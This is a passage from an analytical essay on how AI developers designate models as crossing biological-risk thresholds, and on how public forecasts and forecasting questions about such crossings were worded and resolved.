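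Finally, designations can blur what people know about a model. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, was confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and Anthropic treating it as if it had. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak left out a similar distinction when he called ChatGPT agent the first model "we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk". *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes him next to OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence.

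Developers could avoid this by publishing the decision and the state of the evidence separately, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. They have not always done so. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passed the threshold. In September, Anthropic wrote in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The change may reflect stronger evidence, or Anthropic may simply have omitted the caveat.

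In June, Anthropic supported the CB-1 classification partly by noting that Mythos 5 performed strongly compared with earlier models that the company had been unable to clear. This is a sound reason to keep the safeguards on, since a more capable model is at least as likely to have crossed the threshold. But a series of such designations can rest on one unresolved doubt, and readers may mistake it for accumulating evidence.

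### Missing evidence at the higher threshold

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the burden of proof is reversed at CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A developer needs evidence that a model comes close to supporting the whole process of developing a weapon to conclude that it has crossed the threshold, but need only point to one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it has not. Since nobody can ethically test the whole process, the evidence will always have gaps, which the essay predicts will favour "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith.

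Anthropic's text only partly supports this. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but near the border, relying mainly on two weaknesses that testers had observed. The model rarely produced approaches that experts considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans in which it had found flaws. Both weaknesses are evidence of inability, and failure at one indispensable step can be enough to justify a clearance.

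The essay treats untested steps and failed steps alike, although they are different. Anthropic cited both. It also listed as a limitation that it could not validate the model's biological designs, and so could not tell whether they would work. Under the exclusion standard, that gap would weigh against clearing the model, but Anthropic listed it among the reasons for clearing it, which is the pattern the essay describes.

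Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results because getting the best scientific work out of a model usually takes both scientific expertise and skill with language models. That would be a good reason to doubt that a novice could get such results, but it is a weaker one for CB-2, which concerns a well-resourced team that could hire people with both.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise on a beneficial research problem. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models. Three were experts in the relevant field and three were generalists, and the generalists' teams did better overall. Graders estimated that the teams' output over two days was equivalent to 40 to 95 working days. With only three teams on each side, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is directly relevant to whether a model can replace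 a specialist in the field.

The wording of the threshold also mattered. Two weeks before publishing these findings, Anthropic revised CB-2 so that helping an expert team was no longer enough to cross it. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success, which might have crossed the threshold under the older wording.

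Anthropic restricted the public version's access to advanced biological research anyway. This is consistent with the cost rule, because a developer can think a model has probably not crossed the threshold and still put the probability above c/L. The simple form of the rule also leaves out harm below the threshold, which Anthropic clearly took seriously.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the model that followed in September, agrees that the model probably had not crossed CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated task. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusion. Weak testing helps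 the developer when missing evidence counts towards clearing a model, but hurts the developer under the exclusion standard.

### Intermediate warning levels

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels below them, rather than declaring CB-2 crossed on weak evidence. Each level would be tied to something a developer can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction the model's work needs. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers each protection, and would have to justify any decision not to escalate after seeing that result.

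The cost rule gives a reason for having several levels. If L is 50, extra monitoring that costs 0.05 and prevents a fifth of the harm is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 0.5%. A pause in release that costs 20 and prevents all of the harm requires a probability above 40%, so no single threshold is the right trigger for both. SecureBio also expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at one clear line, so protections that begin only at a distant endpoint would fail to prevent much of the harm.

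A level of this kind would probably have mattered for Mythos 5. If Anthropic had promised stronger protections once a model saved experts four-fifths of their time, the graders' estimates would have triggered them. Anthropic would then have been committed to adding the new filters, rather than adding them at its own discretion.

Anthropic's 2023 policy used similar warning-sign tests, which the company abandoned because they could miss new risks or go off far too early. False alarms would be easier to tolerate if the lower levels triggered low-burden protections. A developer would still need to be able to escalate when no warning level had been reached, because the chosen measurements could miss some risks. The essay leaves the levels to specialists, who would have to decide how much saved time or reduced correction justifies each protection.

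## What a forecast of crossing predicts

A forecast that "a model will cross the biological threshold by the end of next year" could mean that by then a model will have the ability, that tests will have shown that a model has it, or that a developer will have designated a model as having crossed the threshold. Under the demonstration standard, a developer designates a model when tests show the ability, so the last two events happen together. Under the exclusion standard, a developer can designate a model that lacks the ability, so the forecast can be right about the designation but wrong about the model's ability.

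### Three events with one name

| Event | What has to happen by the date | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A released model could give people of the specified kind the help that the threshold describes | Only through tests, which may leave the question open |
| Demonstration | Someone has shown with tests that a model has the ability | By reading the results and judging whether they are strong enough |
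| Designation | A developer has announced that it will treat a model as at or above the threshold | By reading the announcement |

These events can have very different probabilities. For a single new model, let q be the probability that it has the ability. Let s be the probability that tests demonstrate the ability if the model has it, and e the probability that tests fail to exclude the ability if the model lacks it. Suppose also that tests never demonstrate an ability that is absent or exclude one that is present. The probability of designation is then

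- q × s under the demonstration standard
- q + (1 − q) × e under the exclusion standard.

Under the exclusion standard, the developer designates every model that has the ability, which gives the term q, and every model that lacks the ability but the developer can't clear, which gives the term (1 − q) × e. With q = 0.2, s = 0.5 and e = 0.6, 100 such models would divide as follows.

| Model | Number out of 100 | Demonstration standard | Exclusion standard |
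|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, and tests show it | 10 | Designate | Designate |
| Has the ability, but tests do not show it | 10 | Do not designate | Designate |
| Lacks the ability, but tests cannot exclude it | 48 | Do not designate | Designate |
| Lacks the ability, and tests exclude it | 32 | Do not designate | Do not designate |
| Total designated | | 10 | 68 |

For the same models and the same tests, the probability of designation is 0.10 under the demonstration standard and 0.68 under the exclusion standard. All ten models designated under the demonstration standard have the ability, compared with 20 of the 68 (about 29%) designated under the exclusion standard. Someone who gave a model a 20% chance of having the ability should therefore raise that only to 29% on learning that the developer had designated it under the exclusion standard. The exclusion standard is more informative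 when a model is not designated, since none of the 32 cleared models has the ability, while 10 of the 90 undesignated models under the demonstration standard do.

A forecast of designation is also a poor guide to what the forecaster thinks about ability. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of designation under the exclusion standard at 68%. Solving the formula for q gives (0.68 − e) / (1 − e), so q is 36% if the forecaster thinks e is 0.5, 20% if e is 0.6, and zero if e is 0.68. A reader who doesn't know e can conclude only that q is at most 68%. Under the demonstration standard, the probability of designation is instead a minimum for q, because the developer designates only models that have the ability, and not all of them.

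Under the exclusion standard, changes in testing can affect the forecast more than changes in the models. If q doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of designation rises from 0.68 to 0.76. If q stays at 0.2 but the tests become less able to rule out the capability, so that e rises to 0.9, the probability of designation rises to 0.92.

Developers usually release several models before a forecast's deadline, which makes a designation even more likely. Suppose a developer releases three models in that time and none has the ability. With e at 0.6, the probability that it designates at least one is 94% if the three results are independent, and 60% if all three depend on the same inadequate tests. The real figure is probably in between, because developers reuse many of their tests.

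The assumptions also imply that, under the exclusion standard, the first designation comes no later than the release of the first model with the ability, and the first demonstration comes no earlier than that release. A forecaster who gives one date for all three events is therefore assuming that they happen at the same time.

The difference matters to anyone who uses a forecast to estimate danger. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 blog post, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of biologists on the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, defined as more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 2.3% if AI could give novices several specified kinds of help. If 0.3% is the risk without that ability, a 29% chance that a model has it gives an annual risk of about 0.9%. Someone who treated the designation as proof of the ability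 would use 2.3%, more than twice as much.

### What a forecaster needs to know

Forecasting a model's ability requires a view of capability trends and of how far written advice can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. The forecaster can ignore a company's rules for inconclusive tests. To forecast a demonstration of that ability, they also need to know who will run a suitable trial, how many people will take part, when the results will come out, and how they will be scored. If the upper line in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial was out of reach, as Ho and Berg suspected, that trial could not have demonstrated the ability, however capable the model was.

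To forecast designation under the exclusion standard, someone needs to know whether the developer's tests can still clear a model, what its policy requires if they can't, whether its safeguards are ready, and when it plans to release. Much of this was public before Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, lists six biological evaluations of the model that preceded it:

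- On questions about laboratory research, the models had done so well that Anthropic no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out the ability.
- On virology questions with images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the human baseline, as had the model before it.
- On the long virology tasks it scored 69.7%, between the rule-out and rule-in lines.
- In two planning trials, people using a version of the model averaged 50% and 57%. Anthropic had said beforehand that an average of 80% would indicate the ability and that scores below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. The uplift was about 2.1, below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable.
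- On questions about weapons knowledge, it fell well short of the line.
- The outside specialists who probed it found critical errors and did not think it needed the stronger safeguards.

Half of these tests could no longer support a clearance by themselves. In the planning trials, the next model would have needed only a third more uplift to reach 2.8. Under Deloitte's later rubric, the older model's uplift was lower, at 1.53, but readers did not know that yet. Anthropic also reported significant progress towards readying the ASL-3 safeguards, and its policy already used the exclusion standard. A reader could have concluded that Anthropic would probably designate its next top model, even if the reader had no opinion about whether that model would help a novice make a weapon.

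### Four forecasts and what followed

Developers made several forecasts of their own in 2025. Anthropic's appeared in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. OpenAI published one in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a version of its assistant that carries out long web searches, and another in its post on preparing for future biological capabilities. The table lists them alongside the dated forecast in *AI and Biological Risk*.

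| Forecast | Wording | Event it predicted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025 | "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards" | Designation | Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and cleared Claude Sonnet 4 |
| OpenAI, 25 February 2025 | Models "on the cusp" of the ability would cross "in the near future" | Ability | OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without definitive evidence |
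| OpenAI, 18 June 2025 | "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology" | Ability, as OpenAI would assess it | The same designation, 29 days later |
| *AI and Biological Risk*, after August 2025 | AI could support novices with known weapons by "late 2025" | Ability | Tests had not settled the question by then |

#### Anthropic on its next model

Anthropic predicted a need for safeguards. Because its policy followed the exclusion standard, this was a forecast about what Anthropic would do, and on that reading it came true. But Anthropic hedged the forecast twice, with "substantial probability" and "may", and gave no number, so it could have defended the forecast even if the next model had stayed under the older protections.

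"Our next model" was ambiguous too, because the next release contained two models and Anthropic designated only one of them. Anthropic presumably meant the most capable model it would release next, which was Claude Opus 4. A reader who took the phrase to cover both models would count the forecast as half right.

The forecast's meaning changed when Anthropic later restated it. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic recalled noting that future models "would soon be near or cross the threshold". This version is about what models can do, and it is easier to satisfy, because a model that came near the threshold without crossing it would make it true. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, which satisfies the "near" part of the forecast, but that it was unsure whether they had passed them.

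When Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, discussed Claude Opus 4, he distinguished between being unable to rule out a capability and confirming it. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's report for TIME, quotes him as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan also said that Anthropic's modelling suggested it "might be possible" for a user to make a pandemic pathogen. A reader could cite that remark as confirmation of a forecast about ability, but "might be possible" also leaves the question open.

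#### OpenAI, February and June 2025

In February, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats." It based this forecast on current capability trends continuing.

In February, OpenAI classified deep research as Medium, one level below High, after uneven test results. On virology troubleshooting questions, every model beat the average human score, and the best version of deep research reached 62%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the versions with safety training scored 27% and 28%, below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI treated all of its results as lower bounds, so a model that appeared close to a threshold may already have crossed it. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, the same evidence might therefore have led to a High designation.

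OpenAI based the Medium classification on a demonstrated crossing. It wrote that its evaluations "found" that deep research could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, which met the definition of Medium. It made no comparable finding about novices in July. The July designation came less than five months after the February forecast, which fits "the near future", but OpenAI had forecast an ability, and that ability remains unconfirmed.

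Another reason not to count the designation as confirmation of the forecast is that OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent partly because of the same judgement that its earlier models were on the cusp. Treating the designation as confirmation would count that judgement twice.

OpenAI had also rewritten its framework in between. The February wording about novices and known threats fits both versions of High, so this forecast is easier to judge after the change than one that only mentions a risk score. For example, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) concluded in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they could no longer settle their survey question about such a score.

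The June forecast can be read as predicting either a model's ability or its designation. OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach High "as measured by our Preparedness Framework", which makes the company's own assessment part of the predicted event. It conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A month later, OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent and applied the High safeguards, but did not claim to have measured the ability. The forecast was correct if "reach High" means that OpenAI would treat a model as High, but nobody knows whether it was correct if the phrase means that the model would be able to help a novice.

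OpenAI named no date in June. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was slightly more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), saying he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. OpenAI later treated two models as having reached it, without definitive evidence that either had. They were ChatGPT agent, which belongs to the same family as o3, and gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model in OpenAI's next generation. As a forecast of how OpenAI would classify its models, Heidecke's statement came true at least once and probably twice, depending on what counts as a successor.

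OpenAI made the forecast only 29 days before the designation, so it was probably already testing ChatGPT agent in June, or at least had a good idea of what the agent could do. That made the forecast better informed than an outsider's could have been, so its success is weak evidence of OpenAI's skill at predicting models it has not yet built.

#### A forecast with dates from outside the companies

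*AI and Biological Risk* divides the problem by who gets help and whether the weapon is new, and gives a median date for each combination. The forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it.

| Who gets help | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Already passed, by some months | Late 2026 |
| Novices | Late 2025 | Early 2028 |

The dates are for abilities. The post treats help for novices with known weapons as equivalent to Anthropic's CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High, and yet puts it a few months in the future, although both companies had already designated models at those thresholds. This is consistent, because the post takes the companies at their word that they had not established the ability. Someone who scored the date as a prediction of the first designation would find it months late on the day it appeared. (The post's notes list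 forecasts about company announcements as "related" to its dates, so its readers could easily make this mistake.)

The evidence for "late 2025" came largely from the developers. The post cites OpenAI's statement about being on the cusp, the lack of definitive evidence for GPT-5, and Anthropic's inability to rule out the ability for Claude Opus 4. An outsider's agreement based on this evidence is therefore not an independent check. When e is high, a company's failure to rule out the ability is also weak evidence that its model has it, as the move from 20% to 29% illustrates.

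It is still unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold by the forecast date in late 2025. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Its September 2026 statement that Mythos 5.1 has the CB-1 capabilities is closer to a finding that a model has crossed. Even if that judgement is right, Mythos 5.1 came out almost a year after the forecast date, so the judgement does not show whether an earlier model had crossed in time.

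Most tests concern novices, which left less biological evidence about experts and novel weapons, so the post based that forecast on software engineering instead. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every four months, which would bring it to eight hours around April 2026. The post used a stricter 80% success rate, at which the horizon had usually been about a quarter as long. Reaching eight hours at that rate would take two more doublings, which gives December 2026.

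This method assumes that the trend will continue and that an eight-hour software task is about as hard as the research help in question. The post calls the software measure "at best" a very weak proxy for biological ability. It also suggests that "significant" support for experts could mean doubling their speed or halving the budget.

That uncertainty affects whether the forecast has already come true. If speeding up experts is enough, Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 suggests that the ability arrived about half a year before the forecast's median date, without a designation at the upper threshold. If a model must replace a world-leading specialist, as the revised CB-2 requires, the date is still unknown. A designation came before the predicted ability at the lower threshold, but the ability may have come first at the upper one.

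### When the forecaster also makes the declaration

OpenAI and Anthropic each forecast what their own models would do, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided whether to declare the threshold crossed. A developer can influence whether its own forecast comes true, because it can change every quantity in the calculation after publishing the forecast.

This is partly the purpose of forecasting. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have enough lead time to prepare safety and security measures. A forecast that leads a company to prepare can then affect the outcome in different directions:

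- It can make designation more likely by prompting the company to build safeguards, since a company with working safeguards gives up less by switching them on. OpenAI increased its spending on safeguards when it published the February forecast.
- It can make designation less likely by prompting better tests. OpenAI was also developing harder evaluations, which could lower e by giving it grounds to clear a model that fails them.
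- It can make the ability itself less likely. OpenAI's measures for the same model included removing sensitive material from its training data. If a company does more of this because it expects a crossing, its forecast could fail because it was heeded.

Anthropic's advance decision to protect the model that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how far the first of these effects can go. Let a be the probability that a developer applies the safeguards whatever the tests show. The probability of designation under the exclusion standard becomes

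a + (1 − a) × [q + (1 − q) × e].

With the earlier numbers and a at 0.5, the probability of designation rises from 0.68 to 0.84, and the share of designated models that have the ability falls from 29% to 24%. If a is 1, designation is certain and the share falls to 20%, which equals q, so the designation gives no evidence about the model. The test results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 are informative. But once Anthropic had decided to protect the model in advance, the announcement that the safeguards were on could not show that the earlier warning had been accurate.

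Commercial pressure also links the forecast to the outcome. Anthropic argues, Perrigo reports, that its policy gives it a financial reason to finish the safeguards in time, because a delayed release could lose it customers. Its Claude models were bringing in over $2 billion a year at the time. While Anthropic was finishing the measures, Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not want to affect customers and was trying to be "proactively prepared". A company can designate a model on schedule if it has prepared, but may be tempted to clear the model if it has not. Perrigo points out that the company alone judges whether it has followed its policy.

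A developer's forecast of whether it will declare the threshold crossed is therefore partly a statement of intent. It is strong evidence of which safeguards will be on next spring, but weaker evidence of what the next model will be able to do, particularly if the developer itself will judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

We can also judge a warning by whether people prepared in time. Both companies' warnings did well by that measure, because each company had safeguards to apply when it found that it could not clear a model or lacked definitive evidence. A warning can be worthwhile even if what it warned of never happens. But when a designation follows a warning, the company can cite its safeguards as evidence that it prepared well, and readers may mistake this for evidence that it predicted the model's ability correctly.

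Developers could prevent much of this confusion by forecasting the events separately. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI could have forecast that by the end of the year there was a 30% probability that one of its models would be able to help novices, a 5% probability that a trial would show this, and a 90% probability that the company would apply its High safeguards. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with one another and with everything OpenAI published. In July, readers could have marked the safeguards forecast as correct while leaving the capability forecast open.

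## How forecasting questions about crossing were settled

Forecasters had made public predictions about crossing before either company designated a model. Few of the questions specified whether ability, demonstration or designation would count as crossing, so whoever ran a question had to choose afterwards. Forecasters call that decision the question's resolution. A question can resolve as yes, no or void. Organisers often label void questions "ambiguous", and nobody's forecasts on them count.

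### A survey question about OpenAI's scores

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers on AI, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, surveyed 421 people from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, people could also answer the same questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

For one question, forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, an AI system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN". The pre-mitigation score is the system's score before safeguards under the 2023 framework. The median forecast was 30%.

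The 30% came from people who generally expected fast progress in AI. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction, above 10%. Most said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

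The survey asked similar questions about the three other risks that OpenAI scored at the time.

| Risk | Score the question asked about | Median forecast of yes | Organisers' position in May 2025 | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes, because of deep research | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes, because of o3-mini | Yes |
| CBRN | High or higher | 30% | Will resolve as ambiguous | Yes |
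| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | Will resolve as ambiguous | Void |

The CBRN question is the only one of the four for which the final resolution differs from what the organisers announced in May.

The published accounts also differ on the starting score for CBRN. In their May update, Binksmith and colleagues gave the scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's reference model for these questions, as Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. Epoch AI gives Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity. Epoch AI must be right about cybersecurity, because a Medium score for o1-preview would have settled that question before anyone answered it, and the organisers resolved it only when deep research reached Medium in 2025. Binksmith and colleagues probably swapped the two scores, which would put CBRN at Medium.

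The starting score affects how surprising a yes should be. OpenAI had to raise its CBRN score one level from Medium, but would have had to raise it two from Low. If respondents saw the wrong score while answering, that alone may have led some to forecast too low a probability.

### How "ambiguous" became yes

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues explained that they could not resolve the CBRN question because OpenAI's new framework tracked the risk differently. They noted that o3 and o4-mini, then OpenAI's newest models, did not reach High under the new framework either, so the only alternative to resolving it as "ambiguous" was to keep waiting.

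OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High in July. In August, the *GPT-5 System Card* reported that the company had decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". OpenAI did the same for two more models before the end of the year. The objection from May still applied, since OpenAI had not gone back to the old categories, but there were now several designations that might count as a yes.

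Epoch AI doesn't explain why the answer changed. It refers readers to the survey for the reasoning behind each resolution, and mentions the change of framework only to explain why the persuasion question was void. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* identifies Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the May update, as the person in charge of resolutions. He stayed anonymous on the survey's leaderboard for that reason.

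The table compares the wording of the question with what OpenAI had published by the deadline.

| Part of the question | What OpenAI had published by 31 December 2025 | Whether it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "reported by OpenAI" | System cards that treated four models as High | Yes |
| "High or higher" | A level with the same name, but a different definition from 2023 | Probably, since both definitions include help for novices |
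| "on CBRN" | A level for biology and chemistry only | Probably, since a biological threat is one kind of CBRN threat |
| "pre-mitigation score" | No scores of this kind after April, only decisions about which safeguards a model needed | Unclear |
| "as having" | Statements that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of the ability | Only if a designation is enough |

Yes, no and void are all reasonable resolutions. The case for yes is that a score is something a company assigns, and OpenAI had assigned the level High to models whose abilities it judged without counting their safeguards. The case for no is that OpenAI never again published a pre-mitigation score, so it never reported one of High. The case for void is that the question assumed a scoring system that OpenAI abandoned four months into the year.

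Yes is probably the answer that best fits the question's purpose, because the organisers wanted to know whether OpenAI would move a model into the level that requires stronger safeguards, and it did. But in May they had announced a different answer for a reason that still applied, so anyone relying on the yes needs to know why the organisers changed their answer.

The survey had closed in January, so no respondent could adjust their answers in response to the change. But it did affect how people judged their own record. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, registered her answers on 13 December 2024. After the organisers added the resolutions, she reviewed her answers and concluded that she "did fine" on the questions about OpenAI's framework. If the CBRN question had stayed void, her answer to it would not have counted.

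### What Epoch AI concluded about uplift

Epoch AI treats the yes resolution as evidence about what models can do. Respondents gave the event only a 30% chance and it happened, so Epoch AI reasons that they must have underestimated something. They may have overestimated OpenAI's incentive to play down rising risks, but Epoch AI thinks this explains only a small part of the low forecast, since the same incentive would have applied to OpenAI's other scores. It thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much language models could help people with biology.

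To support this, Epoch AI cites OpenAI's 2023 definition of High, which a model could meet by helping either experts or novices. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to help anyone develop truly novel threats. Epoch AI agrees, but says they were wrong to doubt that models would give non-experts meaningful uplift, because GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 11 December, continues to treat GPT-5.2 as High. But the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and that its models "remain on the cusp" of this ability.

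OpenAI had used nearly the same phrase in February 2025 about models that included deep research, which it classified as Medium. It still described its models as being on the cusp after it began to treat them as High, so the change was in how it dealt with models in that position.

GPT-5.2's test results don't settle the matter either. Like the other models in the comparison, it beat the median expert on virology troubleshooting questions. But on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. Such results are only a lower bound on a model's ability, so GPT-5.2 may still have been capable enough.

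In the same system card, OpenAI was firmer where it thought the evidence allowed, writing that GPT-5.2 models "do not have a plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For biology, it neither ruled out the ability nor claimed to have found it.

The yes resolution can't support Epoch AI's conclusion, though Epoch AI hedges it with "seems" and it may turn out to be correct. The best argument for resolving the question as yes is that it asked what OpenAI would report, and a yes in that sense is compatible with GPT-5.2 lacking the ability. If the question was instead about ability, the evidence was still inconclusive at the deadline, and the organisers should have kept the question void.

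The 30% median is also weak evidence of what respondents believed about uplift. Suppose someone in December 2024 thought that an OpenAI model had a 40% chance of having the ability by the end of 2025, and that tests would demonstrate the ability three times out of four if the model had it. Under the demonstration standard, this person should have forecast 30%. Under the exclusion standard, if tests could not rule out the ability in 60% of the models that lacked it, the same person should have forecast 76%. A respondent could have been right about the models and surprised only by how OpenAI handled inconclusive evidence.

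Some respondents did think about how OpenAI would behave, since Epoch AI considers whether they expected it to underreport. Anyone who lowered their forecast because they expected underreporting must have thought OpenAI's models were more likely to have the ability than OpenAI was to report it. Even a respondent who ignored how OpenAI would behave had not predicted a no, because if a forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about three in ten of them should happen.

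Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. That study resembles a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose participants expected language models to reach certain abilities related to biological risk only around 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached one of them within months, by matching a group of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. If this is the study Epoch AI had in mind, it shows that experts underestimated how well models would do on a test, but it doesn't show how much a novice gains from using the model.

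A trial that compares people with and without a model is better evidence of whether people expected too little uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. Hong and colleagues reported that the models in this trial did not produce the large benefit the researchers had expected. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and it ended before GPT-5.2 came out, but its result gives no reason to think that people had expected too little uplift.

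The organisations behind the survey also emphasised different findings. Epoch AI lists CBRN risk and company revenue among the things respondents most notably underestimated. The AI Futures Project's short summary of the same survey mentions revenue but not CBRN. Only Epoch AI's account would lead a reader to think that biological ability had advanced faster than expected.

### The same question on Metaculus

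The Metaculus question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), had the same wording and a deadline of 31 December 2025. In July 2025, the forecast was 40%, from nine people. The question was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2026, but in July 2026 Metaculus still showed no resolution and a forecast of 10%.

The forecast fell even though OpenAI designated at least three more models after ChatGPT agent. If the forecasters had thought designations counted, they should have moved close to 100%. They may have thought that OpenAI no longer published the score the question asked about, or that OpenAI had not found the ability. But with so few forecasters, one or two new forecasts could have moved the number a long way, so the fall is weak evidence of how forecasters in general understood the question.

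Neglect and ambiguity probably both contributed to the CBRN question going unresolved. It had nine forecasters, and few people would have asked for an answer. But Metaculus resolved the matching questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy as yes, with only eight and six forecasters respectively. Those two were easier to resolve because OpenAI had published the relevant scores before it changed its framework. The CBRN question required someone to make a disputable decision, which is easy to put off when a question gets little attention.

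Another Metaculus question, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), uses the new framework's category name instead of the old one. It asks when OpenAI will first report each risk level for "Biological and Chemical". It opened on 1 July 2025, 16 days before OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High. In November, its estimates were still 14 April 2026 for High and 16 August 2027 for Critical.

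Only one person had made a forecast, and nobody had commented. The forecaster may have entered the April date before the designation and never updated it. Or they may have thought that treating a model as High does not count as reporting that it "has achieved" that level, in which case the estimate was still reasonable in November. A reader who saw the April date without knowing this history could easily conclude that OpenAI's stronger safeguards were still months away, when they had been in place since July.

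### Anthropic's first ASL-3 model

Two months earlier, whoever resolved a Manifold market about Anthropic faced the same choice. People bet play money on how Anthropic's first ASL-3 model would qualify for that level. Under the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy, a model could qualify through dangerous knowledge or through its ability to act on its own. The market was to resolve on the first clear public disclosure that Anthropic had trained a model and "found it to qualify".

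When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, a participant asked whether that settled the market. The market's creator thought it was a close call but declined to resolve the market, noting that Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. The creator said they would resolve the market as yes if Anthropic claimed to have passed its CBRN threshold before its thresholds for AI research or software engineering.

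This decision fits the market's wording, because "found" requires a finding and Anthropic had said that it had not made one. The choice of verb can affect how a question is settled. The survey question was about what OpenAI would report, and the organisers eventually accepted a designation made without definitive evidence, whereas the market's creator did not accept one that Anthropic made on a similar basis.

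On the creator's reading, the event came much later than the safeguards. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities is close to a finding, but the company made it in September 2026, 16 months after it designated Claude Opus 4. The creator would still have to decide whether CB-1, which covers only chemical and biological weapons, is the same threshold as the older CBRN one.

Other forecasters seem to have been unsure which reading would apply. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, lists a 37% forecast that Anthropic would announce by the end of the year that one of its systems "is ASL-3", although Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections months earlier. The post also lists a 65% forecast on the question about OpenAI's CBRN score, although OpenAI had already designated ChatGPT agent as High capability.

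These numbers make more sense as forecasts of how someone would resolve the questions. Let w be the probability that whoever resolves a question counts the existing designation, and let f be the probability that the company announces an actual finding before the deadline. Leaving aside the chance that the question is void, the forecast should be

w + (1 − w) × f.

If f is 10%, the 37% forecast implies that w is 30%, and the 65% forecast implies that w is about 61%. If f is zero, w equals the forecast itself. Either way, most of each forecast reflects a guess about how someone would interpret the question. Anyone who read the 37% as the chance that Anthropic's models would become dangerous that year would be badly misled.

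### Questions that outlast their thresholds

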